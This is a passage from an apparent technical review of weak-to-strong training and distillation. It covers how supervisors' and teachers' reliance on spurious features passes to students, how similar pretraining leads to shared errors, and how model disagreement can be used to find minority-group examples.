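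Spurious features can break this assumption. Suppose two of three Waterbirds supervisors label by background and one labels by bird. They agree only on the majority group, so the student warms up on images where the bird and background match the same label. If its pretraining makes the bird the stronger feature, the student will rely mostly on the bird, agree most with the one good supervisor and give that supervisor the most weight. If the background is the stronger feature, it will give the other two more weight. If all three label by background, they also agree on the minority images, so the warm-up includes those images with the wrong labels.

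The supervisors in the main experiments could well share a bias, because they had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seeds. Jeon and colleagues also tried supervisors trained on data from different cameras, hospitals and periods, which are less likely to share one. With these supervisors, average accuracy was 51.2% with learned weights and 49.4% with equal weights.

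RAVEN's advantage looks larger in PGR than in accuracy. With three supervisors, its average PGR on the shifted image datasets was 55% higher than with equal weights, but accuracy rose only from 49.7% to 52.0%. Using three equally weighted supervisors instead of one added 2.9 points. RAVEN also matched a student trained only on the best supervisor (51.7%), which could not be identified in practice without true labels.

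The student gave the best supervisor the highest weight in most runs, including every run on FMoW. On the other two datasets, it tended to give the highest weight to a worse supervisor when the supervisors' accuracies were far apart, which is when a wrong choice does the most harm.

Jeon and colleagues report the students' results as averages over whole test sets, but they break down the supervisors' accuracy on iWildCam by camera location. Different supervisors did best at different locations. RAVEN gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset, so it cannot give more weight to one supervisor on the majority group and to another on the minority group. Jeon and colleagues tried a separate set of weights for each example, which would allow this, but average accuracy fell to 50.1%. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of training so many weights.

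### Why the results on balanced data differ

The two results on balanced data come from different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared a classifier before and after self-training on new data, while Liu and colleagues compared students trained on balanced and imbalanced data. To compare the results, one can take the classifier with score 2y + s and vary the labels and the minority fraction.

The table below shows the ratio of the classifier's spurious weight to its core weight after one step of size 1. The classifier learns either from its own labels or from those of a biased supervisor, which labels all of the majority group and 40% of the minority group correctly. The ratio starts at 0.50, and the classifier gets the minority group wrong when the ratio is above 1.

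| Labels | 5% minority examples | 50% minority examples |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| A biased supervisor's | 0.57 | 1.38 |

Balanced data help in the first row but do harm in the second. The classifier starts out right on the minority group, so training on its own labels there reduces its reliance on the spurious feature. The supervisor's labels on the same examples are mostly wrong, so training on them increases that reliance. When the minority fraction is 5%, there are too few such examples to change much in one step. Longer training on the supervisor's labels would eventually make the classifier wrong on the minority group at either fraction, but this would happen much faster with balanced data.

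Updating the labels matters because a classifier that improves also labels better in the next step, while a wrong label that is never updated stays wrong however much the student learns. How often the classifier updates its labels seems to matter less than how good the initial labels are. On the ten digits with 95% correlation, Chen and colleagues also tried only 3, 6 or 30 rounds of labelling, with many passes through the data in each. Accuracy rose every time, though relabelling at every step gave better results in the same computing time.

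Several weak-to-strong methods fall between fixed labels and self-training. The auxiliary confidence loss mixes the supervisor's fixed label with the student's current answer, so it can benefit from balanced data, and can fail, in the same way as self-training. RAVEN changes the labels during training, but only by shifting weight between supervisors, so it can't correct a label that all of them get wrong. Liu and colleagues propose a second round of training that uses the student's confidence to select images but keeps the supervisor's labels.

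### Learned bias and estimation noise

The supervisor's errors can also have different causes. In the work by Chen and colleagues, the first classifier learned to use the spurious feature because that feature predicted the label in its training data. More data of the same kind would not remove this bias.

The regression theory of Liu and colleagues does not include this bias. It assumes that the supervisor can represent the true answer exactly and errs only because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. With enough labelled data, the supervisor would be right on both groups, even if only 5% of those data came from the minority. The predicted penalty for a mismatch between η_u and η_ℓ arises because the supervisor's estimates are less reliable on a mix of groups that differs from the one it learned from.

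The theory and the image experiments therefore support the same conclusion, but possibly for different reasons. This is clearest in ImageNet-9, where the biased supervisor's training images contain no minority examples. Training on more images of this kind could not teach it whether to use the object or the background, so its reliance on the background is likely to be a learned bias.

One could tell the causes apart by training several supervisors on separate samples with the same group proportions. Averaging their predictions should help if they fail on different minority examples, because the errors are then largely noise, but it will preserve the errors if they fail on the same ones. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues on shifted image datasets, students of three equally weighted supervisors did better than students of one, which suggests that some of the errors varied between supervisors.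 On the shifted text classification tasks, however, the students of three supervisors did slightly worse in all five comparisons.

### Choosing unlabelled data in practice

The self-training result applies when someone has a reasonably good classifier and can keep training it. For example, a hospital might have a model trained on images from one scanner, along with a large archive of unlabelled images from other scanners. The archive's variety helps if the model classifies most of the archive correctly using features that don't depend on the scanner.

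Liu and colleagues' result applies when the labels are fixed, for instance because the annotators have finished their work or an older model can only be queried. If the annotators or model mislabel most minority examples, it is better to get true labels for some of those examples, or to leave them out, than to balance the data with bad labels.

One could also combine the approaches by first training a student on weak labels and then letting it relabel balanced data. By the reasoning above, this can work even with a biased supervisor, as long as the student relies more on the core feature than on the spurious one when it starts relabelling. Checking that condition requires some true labels from the minority group, because a student that relies on the background also grows more confident as it trains on its own labels.

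## Distillation experiments with planted shortcuts

In distillation, one model (the teacher) trains another (the student), usually so that a small model can do the work of a large one on cheaper hardware. Liu and colleagues describe distillation as closely related to weak-to-strong training, but with the roles reversed. Researchers have planted spurious features, or shortcuts, in the teacher's data, the student's data or both. These experiments help show whether a bias comes from the teacher or the student picks it up by itself.

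### Learning from probabilities

A distilled student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all the possible answers, and often from true labels as well. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, write the training objective as a mixture:

L = (1 − α) · CE(true label, student) + α · CE(teacher's probabilities, student)

CE is again cross-entropy, and α sets how much weight the teacher's predictions get. Many researchers also use a temperature T, which divides the teacher's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. If the teacher's scores are 4 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", the probabilities are 98% and 2% at T = 1, but 73% and 27% at T = 4. A higher temperature therefore gives the student more information about the teacher's uncertainty.

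### Better averages and weaker subgroups

Lukasik and colleagues asked whether distillation helps all subgroups in a dataset equally. They mostly used a teacher and a student of the same size, and compared the student with an identical network trained on true labels alone. The subgroups were mainly classes, such as kinds of animal or object. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all classes, followed by the accuracy on the ten worst classes. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes. In its unbalanced version, the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest.

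| Dataset | True labels only | Distillation | Distillation with a weight for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 / 52.1 | 75.2 / 54.7 | 75.4 / 56.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unbalanced | 43.2 / 2.3 | 45.4 / 0.9 | 48.6 / 4.2 |
| ImageNet | 76.4 / 23.6 | 76.4 / 22.0 | 76.6 / 23.2 |

On the unbalanced photographs, distillation raised average accuracy by two points but cut the already very low accuracy on the worst classes by more than half. When Lukasik and colleagues used the student as the teacher of a new student, accuracy on the ten worst classes fell to zero. They tried six combinations of larger and smaller networks on ImageNet. Accuracy on the ten worst classes fell by between 0.4 and 3.8 points in all six, with no clear relation to the difference in size.

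Distillation did not always hurt rare classes. In an equally unbalanced dataset with only ten classes, it raised accuracy on the worst class from 60.3% to 64.7%. Lukasik and colleagues attribute the harm to classes that the teacher confidently misclassifies. On the unbalanced photographs, they sorted the classes into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. In five of these sets, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher.

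They found a similar pattern in census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000. Distillation raised the student's balanced accuracy from 76.2% to 79.3%, but among Asian and Pacific Islander men, its accuracy fell by 5.9 points on low earners and rose by 19.6 points on high earners. Across the whole dataset, accuracy rose by 7.4 points on high earners and fell by 1.2 points on low earners, so the student had become more likely to predict a high income. Some of the harm to subgroups may therefore come from a shifted decision threshold, which would be easier to fix than a bias in what the student has learned.

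The last column of the table shows the correction that Lukasik and colleagues propose. It replaces the single α with a weight for each class, which they estimate from held-out examples with true labels:

α_y = average of (probability of the right class − mean probability of a wrong class), or 0 if this is negative

Where the teacher does badly, the student uses the true labels instead. This improved results on the worst classes in all three rows, though on ImageNet those results were still slightly worse than with true labels alone.

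Weighting the teacher's labels by class would do little to correct for a spurious feature. Suppose a teacher gives the right label a probability of 0.95 for waterbirds on water and 0.2 for waterbirds on land. If 5% of waterbirds are on land, the weight for the class is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.6, or about 0.83. The teacher's labels for waterbirds on land would then get this weight too, when they should get zero. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) argues more broadly that common remedies such as temperature scaling and confidence-based filtering soften the effect of the teacher's biases but still train the student to imitate the teacher.

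Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested distillation on datasets with known spurious features, including Waterbirds. The performance gap between ordinary test examples and hard ones that expose a shortcut was often wider for students than for their teachers. Larger teachers did not reliably produce less biased students. It is unclear how much the gap widened on average. Cheng and colleagues report 12.7 points, but they also report that students fell behind their teachers by 5.1 points on ordinary examples and 7.3 on hard ones, which implies a widening of 2.2 points.

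The distilled students did better on ordinary examples than models of the same size trained without a teacher, and about equally well on hard ones. Compared with direct training, distillation therefore widened the gap mainly by improving accuracy on the majority, with little or no loss on the minority.

### A shortcut in the student's data

A student can learn a shortcut from a teacher that doesn't use it. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) distilled the ability to tell five kinds of wading bird apart from networks trained on ImageNet. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, without true labels. Each of the students' training images had a handwritten digit pasted into a corner, a different digit for each kind of bird. In the test images, the digits were random.

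| Teacher and student | Teacher's accuracy, digits on all test images | Student: no digits | Student: digits on half the images | Student: digits on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | 97.2% | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% |
| WideResNet101, MobileNetV4 | 98.4% | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% |
| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormerV2 | 99.6% | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% |

Guessing would give 20%. The teachers ignored the digits, so the students must have learned to rely on them from their own training images. When every training image has a digit, a student can match the teacher's answers by reading the digit and ignoring the bird.

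Including images without digits in training helped less than one might expect. In the half-and-half condition, half of the training images and half of the test images had digits. If the students were as accurate on test images without digits as students trained without any digits, they classified only 35% to 77% of the test images with digits correctly.

### The effect of model size

Small models may rely more on a shortcut than large ones, even with the same data. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, tested this on models that identify which of 102 web services an encrypted connection belongs to. The models can't read the content, so they use the size, direction and timing of the packets. The teacher had 2.3 million parameters and the student 101,000.

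Abbasi planted a feature with eight possible values and assigned one value to each service, so about 13 services shared each value. The feature showed the assigned value with probability ρ and a random value otherwise. Abbasi measured performance by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses and gives every service equal weight. Reliance on the feature is the macro-F1 with the feature set to the right value minus the macro-F1 with it set to a wrong one.

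| Model | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.103 | 0.800 |
| Student trained directly | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.945 |
| Distilled student | 0.000 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.870 |

At ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, both students relied on the feature nearly twice as much as the teacher, and distillation made little difference. Abbasi had predicted that distillation would increase reliance, but averaged over ρ = 0.9 and ρ = 1.0, the distilled students relied on the feature 0.032 less than the directly trained ones. Their reliance was slightly higher at 0.9 and lower by a larger amount at 1.0. The lower confidence bound on the average difference is −0.071, so a symmetric interval would have an upper bound of about +0.007 and include zero. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that distillation protects against shortcuts.

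The difference between large and small models could simply reflect how well they recognise the services. Suppose that, from the packets alone, a model estimates that the right service is r times as likely as a rival, but the planted feature shows the rival's value. At ρ = 0.9, the feature shows a service's own value with probability 0.9125 and any particular other value with probability 0.0125. An ideal classifier would therefore divide r by 0.9125/0.0125 = 73, and would change its answer if r were below 73. At ρ = 0.5, it would divide r by only 9.

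A model that classifies the packets more accurately will more often be confident enough in its prediction that a misleading value does not change it. In Abbasi's main experiments, the teachers scored 4.8 to 7.1 points higher in macro-F1 than any student. If this explanation is right, a large model would lose much of its advantage on a task that is hard for it. The shortcut experiment used only one size of student and one artificial feature, so it does not show how reliance on shortcuts generally changes with model size.

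### A shortcut in the teacher's data

Abbasi also gave the planted feature only to the teacher. The student could not learn to rely on it, and its macro-F1 did not change. But the student became more overconfident when the teacher had learned with a reliable shortcut (ρ = 0.9 or 1.0). Its calibration error, the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.0086 higher than with a teacher for which the feature was random. The likely explanation is that the shortcut made the teacher more confident than the packets alone would justify, and the student learned to match that confidence without having the feature.

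The effect is small, just under one percentage point. The same students became slightly better at recognising traffic from services that were not in their training data, although Abbasi had predicted the opposite.

A teacher trained on clean data can also protect a student from a shortcut. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tested this by training models to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. They trained the teacher on a fifth of the images, without a shortcut. The student learned from the rest, which had true labels but also a planted mark that correlated with the disease. The mark was faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed position, or a square whose position varied.

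Boland and colleagues measured the difference in detection rate between X-rays where the mark agreed with the training pattern and X-rays where it disagreed. The table gives this difference for a shortcut prevalence of 85% in the student's data. A difference of zero would mean the mark had no effect.

| Planted mark | Trained without marks | Trained with marks, no teacher | Trained with marks, clean teacher |
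|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Square, fixed place | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Square, varying place | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

They then contaminated the teacher's data, adding the mark to 5%, 10% or 15% of its X-rays that showed a collapsed lung and to none of the others. The student's data stayed at 85%. With the varying square, the student still did about as well at 15% contamination as a model trained without marks. With noise or the fixed square, its accuracy and the difference in detection rates were already noticeably worse at 5%.

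Boland and colleagues explain this by how easily a network can detect each mark. The low percentages also somewhat understate how informative the marks were. The teacher's dataset contained about 290 X-rays with a collapsed lung, so 5% is only about 15 images, but no healthy X-ray in that dataset had the mark, so it always indicated disease. For anyone assembling a clean dataset, a rare mark that occurs in only one class may matter more than its frequency suggests.

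### Teaching more than the answers

The protection in the X-ray experiments depended on training the student to agree with the teacher at intermediate layers as well as in its final answers. Boland and colleagues did this by attaching small classifiers, called probes, to the intermediate layers of both networks. The next table compares versions of the method when the mark predicted the disease perfectly in the student's data.

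| Planted mark | No teacher | Final answers only | Final answers and five intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Square, fixed place | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Square, varying place | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Chormai and colleagues found something similar with SubDistill, a method that trains the student's layers to match the parts of the teacher's internal representation that matter for the five birds. When every training image had a digit on it, SubDistill raised the students' accuracy from 24–46% to 58–86%. The teacher's final answers fit both the bird and the digit, so they don't indicate which one the student should use. The teacher's internal layers provide that information because they respond to the bird.

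Some of these experiments also benefited from tuning on validation images without the spurious correlation. Chormai and colleagues used images with random digits, and the X-ray experiments used images in which the mark was equally common in both classes. Boland and colleagues had no such images in an experiment with synthetic brain scans. The method still reduced the bias there, but not to the level of a model trained on unbiased scans.

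In work on language models, *When Teachers Mislead* (2026) filters the teacher's guidance instead. For each token (a word or part of a word), it compares how much the teacher and student disagree with and without the prompt. It discards guidance that strongly affects the student but depends little on the prompt, such as formatting habits. This improved on ordinary distillation for both language and vision-language models. The filter would probably not remove a shortcut like the background in Waterbirds, because the background is part of the input.

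### When the student is the stronger model

The clearest warning for weak-to-strong training is that a student can learn a shortcut from its own data even when its labels are good. Chormai and colleagues' students learned the digits although their teachers were almost always right, so better labels could not have helped. A strong student has an advantage if its pretraining has already made the core feature easy to use. But the same dependence on data appeared in the image benchmarks of Liu and colleagues, where students of a balanced supervisor nearly always gained more when their unlabelled data included more minority images.

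The effect of model size is harder to apply to weak-to-strong training. If smaller models rely more on shortcuts, the weak supervisor is likely to be more biased than a large student trained on true labels would be. But a student trained on weak labels may still learn the shortcut, even if it can recognise the core feature, because the training objective also rewards it for repeating the supervisor's mistakes.

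Distillation also usually has access to true labels, whereas in weak-to-strong training the only labels may come from the supervisor. Abbasi's distilled students gave true labels a weight of 0.1, Boland and colleagues used them throughout, and the correction by Lukasik and colleagues relies on them where the teacher fails. Wrong answers also pass on more bias than a good teacher's answers do. When Abbasi trained students only on the teacher's top answers, the students showed no sign of following that particular teacher, but this teacher was about 96% accurate, so its answers were nearly the same as the true labels.

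Boland and colleagues came closest to the weak-to-strong setting when they used simpler networks as teachers. With AlexNet as its teacher, a ResNet-18 student reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.75 on the marked X-rays, compared with 0.49 to 0.55 without a teacher. A DenseNet-121 student with a ResNet-18 teacher reached 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.50 to 0.53. These teachers were simpler in design but not smaller, since AlexNet has several times as many parameters as ResNet-18. The results suggest that a less capable teacher can reduce a more capable student's reliance on a shortcut if the teacher's own data are clean and the student also has true labels.

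Abbasi's experiment could be reversed to test the harder case. The small model, trained at ρ = 0.9, would label traffic for the large model, which would receive no true labels. Setting the planted feature to a wrong value would then show whether the large model's reliance on it stays near the 0.10 it had with true labels or rises towards the small model's 0.19.

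## Supervisors and students with similar pretraining

A strong student may have learned a shortcut before it is trained on any weak labels. If both models associate cows with grass, for example, the student is more likely to copy the supervisor's wrong labels for cows on sand, because those labels fit the association it already learned. Researchers usually can't see which shortcuts a pretrained model has, so they compare models' mistakes.

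### Measuring shared mistakes

Error consistency is an older measure that researchers designed to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Let c_obs be the share of examples on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp the share one would expect from independent models with the same accuracies. Then

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means the two models' mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts, and a value of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same examples.

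Suppose two models are each 90% accurate, both are wrong on every example in a minority group that makes up 5% of the data, and their other errors are independent. Each model is then wrong on 5/95 of the majority group.

- Both are right on 0.95 × (90/95)² ≈ 0.8526 of the examples.
- Both are wrong on 0.05 + 0.95 × (5/95)² ≈ 0.0526.
- c_obs is therefore about 0.905, while c_exp is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
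- k is 0.085/0.18, or about 0.47.

This is a substantial overlap, but the number alone is not enough to tell which examples both models get wrong. Two models that both fail on the same 5% of blurred images would also score 0.47. If the minority group made up only 0.5% of the data, as in the BFFHQ faces, and both models were still 90% accurate, k would fall to about 0.05, even though both would still get every minority example wrong.

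Calculating k separately for each group does not help here. In the majority group, k is zero because the errors are independent. In the minority group, both models are always wrong, so they agree exactly as often as chance predicts and k is undefined (0/0). Counting how many of the supervisor's minority-group mistakes the student would make without its supervision is more informative.

Goel and colleagues extended error consistency to a measure they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as k, but two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question count as a disagreement, and the models' probabilities replace their top answers. For a question with m options,

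observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) · p₂(option)

chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average of 1/(m − 1)

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The observed agreement is how often the models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. With two options and only each model's top answer, CAPA equals error consistency, so the example above also applies to CAPA.

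### Similarity and weak-to-strong gain

In their weak-to-strong experiments, Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar each supervisor and its student were before the student trained on weak labels. Students gained more on tasks where the two models were less similar (r = −0.85 between similarity and gain).

"Gain" here means improvement over the student's own starting accuracy, unlike elsewhere in this field. On average, the students started at 75.1% and reached 82.5% after training, while the supervisors were at 79.2% and the strong ceilings at 86.3%. The students therefore gained 7.4 points by this measure, but finished only 3.3 points above their supervisors.

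Much of the correlation between similarity and gain comes from differences in accuracy. A student that starts far behind its supervisor has more to gain, and the two models can't be very similar. If one model is 90% accurate and the other 70%, their error consistency can't exceed 0.41, even if the weaker model repeats every mistake of the better one. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation shrank to −0.35. It remained statistically significant, but similarity then accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in gain, compared with 72% of the total variation without the control.

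Similarity varied mainly between tasks, and on any one task the 12 pairs of models were about equally similar. The 180 training runs are therefore closer to 15 independent observations, and they indicate on which tasks weak labels help most. They provide little evidence on whether someone with a fixed task would do better by choosing a less similar student. Goel and colleagues also left out three weaker supervisors because their labels made the students worse on some tasks, so the correlation excludes some of the failures. They say they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

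### Mistakes that the strong ceiling shares

Their results allow a more direct check on shared pretraining, because three of the supervisors come from the same model families as the students, and models in one family presumably share much of their training data. The table shows how often the student repeated the supervisor's mistake on test examples that the strong ceiling got right, with same-family pairs in bold.

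| Supervisor | Gemma student | Qwen student | Llama student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | **29.0%** | 25.0% | 27.7% |
| Qwen | 30.6% | **26.7%** | 27.9% |
| Llama | 29.0% | 22.8% | **26.6%** |
| Phi | 32.1% | 28.9% | 31.0% |

Belonging to the same family made no visible difference to copying. Excluding Phi, which has no student of its own family, the average is 27.4% for same-family pairs and 27.2% for the others.

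However, the table leaves out the examples that the supervisor and the ceiling both get wrong, where shared shortcuts would do the most harm. The student got only about 12% of these right. Even these may not be real corrections, because Goel and colleagues found that retraining a model on a different random half of the data flips about 11% of its predictions.

The two models were both wrong on 10.8% of the test examples, which is slightly more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Combining these averages gives a rough estimate that the students repeated 60% of their supervisors' mistakes, and would have made about three quarters of those even after training on true labels. Many of the examples that both models got wrong may simply be hard or have wrong answer keys. But they would also include any that both models got wrong because of a shared shortcut, and PGR would not reveal that shortcut,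 because the ceiling model gets those examples wrong too.

### Shared errors among many language models

Goel and colleagues also asked whether errors grow more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on two sets of hard questions, and in all 14 subjects of one set, MMLU-Pro. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

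Pretraining is probably not the only cause, because the trend was steeper for models with instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. For example, the CAPA of a Falcon model and a Llama model of similar size was 0.04 before instruction tuning and 0.17 after. Developers may be using similar instruction data.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more models with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, this rate averaged 42%, compared with 13% if models picked wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

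Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by an estimated 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was an estimated 5 points higher on the first leaderboard and 13.5 on the second. Accurate models from different companies can therefore agree on wrong answers more often than models of average accuracy from the same company.

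Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error, and these questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models.

More recent work has found shared errors among newer models too, and has looked at what they do to methods that combine several models:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
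- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed together on about 3% of questions. This is far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict, even with only one model per provider. The estimate rests on 16 joint failures in one set of questions and 6 in another.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. Forecasts are a poor test of shared bias, though, because any two sensible forecasters will be wrong together when an unlikely event occurs.

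The second result is the most relevant to minority groups. Models can have a low average correlation with each other and still all fail on the same small set of examples, so adding more supervisors, as RAVEN does, would not help with those examples.

A weak supervisor is by definition less capable than its student, which may reduce the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judge which of two responses is better. The errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and less accurate, openly available ones was only 0.07. The experiment does not identify the cause. The problem may be worse with human supervisors, because pretraining text contains so many human judgments.

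### How differences filter out noise

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why a supervisor and student that differ might work well together. In its theory, both models learn by linear regression on frozen features. The supervisor's features span d_w independent directions, the student's span d_s, and the two sets overlap in d_o directions. The supervisor learns from n true labels with random noise of variance σ², and the student learns from N weak labels.

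The noise leads the supervisor to slightly wrong weights, which would be different if it had learned from another sample. Dong and colleagues calculate how much of this variance reaches the student:

supervisor's variance = σ²/(n − d_w − 1) · d_w

student's variance = σ²/(n − d_w − 1) · [d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)]

In the directions both models share, the student can fit the supervisor's errors and copies them, however many weak labels it gets. In the supervisor's other directions, the errors are unrelated to anything the student can represent, so they act like random noise and average out as N grows. Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's brand. If the supervisor uses the car's shape and the student uses the logo, the supervisor's errors about shapes have no consistent relation to logos.

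Their simulations used d_w = 200 and d_s = 100. With 300 true labels and 10,000 weak ones, the formulas give these variances, in multiples of σ²:

| Model | Variance |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 2.02 |
| Student, overlap of 90 directions | 0.92 |
| Student, overlap of 10 directions | 0.12 |
| Strong model trained directly on the 300 true labels | 0.50 |

Both students beat the supervisor, but the similar one does worse than the same model trained directly on the supervisor's labelled data. The simulations showed this pattern too. If the models are very alike and the true labels are still available, it may be better to skip the weak supervisor.

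Dong and colleagues also tested the idea on a real task, estimating people's ages from photographs. They kept CLIP as the student and varied the supervisor among five ResNet image models. PGR tended to be higher when less of the supervisor's feature space overlapped with the student's. It also rose when they added noise to the labels, which is expected if the student's advantage comes from filtering noise.

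A learned shortcut is bias rather than variance, so the variance formula does not cover it. For bias, the theory gives only an upper limit, which is the supervisor's bias plus the error the student would make with perfect labels. The theory also assumes that both models can represent the right answer almost exactly. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise until it no longer dominated, the student could fail to beat its supervisor. Li and Cai's least-squares result covers fixed errors, but under that result the student does not lose the supervisor's reliance on backgrounds if it can represent that reliance too.

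In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that a student with the same features as its supervisor can still have a lower squared error if the supervisor was under-regularized, meaning that its training allowed weights that were too large. The student improves by shrinking these weights. In their simplest setting, with plenty of weak labels, it shrinks them all by the same factor, so its predictions have the same signs as the supervisor's. In a classification task, such a student would have a lower squared error but still make every one of its supervisor's mistakes.

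### Shortcuts in a dissimilar student

Giving the student different pretraining from its supervisor could reduce copying, but a student can reproduce a shortcut without having the same feature. In the earlier example, the supervisor labels birds by background, s, which matches the bird, y, in 95% of images. Suppose the student has no feature for the background but does have one for the colour tone of the image, c, which matches the background in 97.5% of images regardless of the bird. Trained by least squares on the weak labels, the student learns about 0.33y + 0.67c and is wrong on 97.5% of the minority group. If the tone matches the background in only 90% of images, the student learns about 0.67y + 0.32c and gets the whole minority group right. The result depends on whether the colour tone matches the background more often than the bird does.

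The student may also have a shortcut that its supervisor lacks. For example, the distilled students that learned to read handwritten digits in the corners of bird photographs had teachers that ignored the digits. Measures of similarity can make such a pair look ideal. If a supervisor and student are each 95% accurate and fail on separate 5% groups, their error consistency is −0.05, which makes them less alike than independent models, but the student still gets every example in its own minority group wrong.

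The supervisor's labels are correct for that group, so training on them could in principle remove the student's shortcut. The experiments by Goel and colleagues suggest that this works better on the training examples than on new ones. Where only the supervisor was right, the student's accuracy was 59% on training examples and 42% on test examples. Where only the ceiling was right, it was 56% on training examples and 72% on test examples. On new examples, the students relied on what they had learned in pretraining.

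In the regression theory of Liu and colleagues, the gain grows as the supervisor and student encode the groups more differently. But even completely different encodings do not guarantee a gain if their data contain different fractions of minority examples.

A direct test would keep the task, the data and the supervisor fixed and compare students of equal accuracy but different pretraining. Researchers would count how many of the supervisor's mistakes on minority examples each student makes before and after training. This requires true labels for some minority examples, so the test could use Waterbirds, which already has them.

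## Using disagreement to find minority examples

Checking whether a student repeats its supervisor's mistakes on minority examples requires true labels for some of those examples. Random sampling finds few of them when they make up only 5% of the data. A model that relies on a spurious feature tends to fail on minority examples, so its errors, or its disagreements with another model, should contain a higher proportion of them than a random sample does. Researchers first used this idea on datasets where the true labels were known but each example's group was not.

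### Searching with true labels

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit was right on only 50% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, while one trained on the same images to name the colour scored almost 100%. A spurious feature therefore reduced accuracy only when it was easier to learn than the intended one. The network then fitted the majority group early in training, while its loss on the minority group rose at first.

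Their algorithm uses this delay to train two networks side by side on the same batches:

1. The first network learns with generalized cross-entropy, as in Liu and colleagues' second round of training, because its preference for easy examples strengthens the network's reliance on the spurious feature.
2. The second network learns with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example's loss is multiplied by a weight, W = CE₁ / (CE₁ + CE₂), where CE₁ and CE₂ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on that example.

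Suppose that, for a gull in a forest, the first network gives the true label a probability of 0.05 and the second gives it 0.5. The losses are 3.0 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a gull at sea, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.8, the weight is 0.19. The second network therefore learns mostly from images the first one gets wrong. On coloured digits, where colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, this weighting raised accuracy on balanced test images from 35% to 63%.

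*Just Train Twice* separates the two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop before it can fit the rare examples.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new network on all the data, with each example in the error set repeated a fixed number of times.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. They made up 19.1% of the error set but only 1.2% of the training data. The rates reported for the four groups imply an error set of about 257 images, of which about 118 belonged to the minority groups. Slightly more than half of the error set was waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing these majority-group images lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with another from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so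 the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, compared two versions of one model instead of comparing a model with the labels:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and keep a copy from early in training.
2. Run both versions on held-out examples without labels, and rank the examples by how far the two sets of probabilities differ.
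3. Obtain true labels for the examples at the top of the ranking, in some cases as few as 20.
4. Fine-tune only the output layer of the finished network on these examples, drawing equally from each class.

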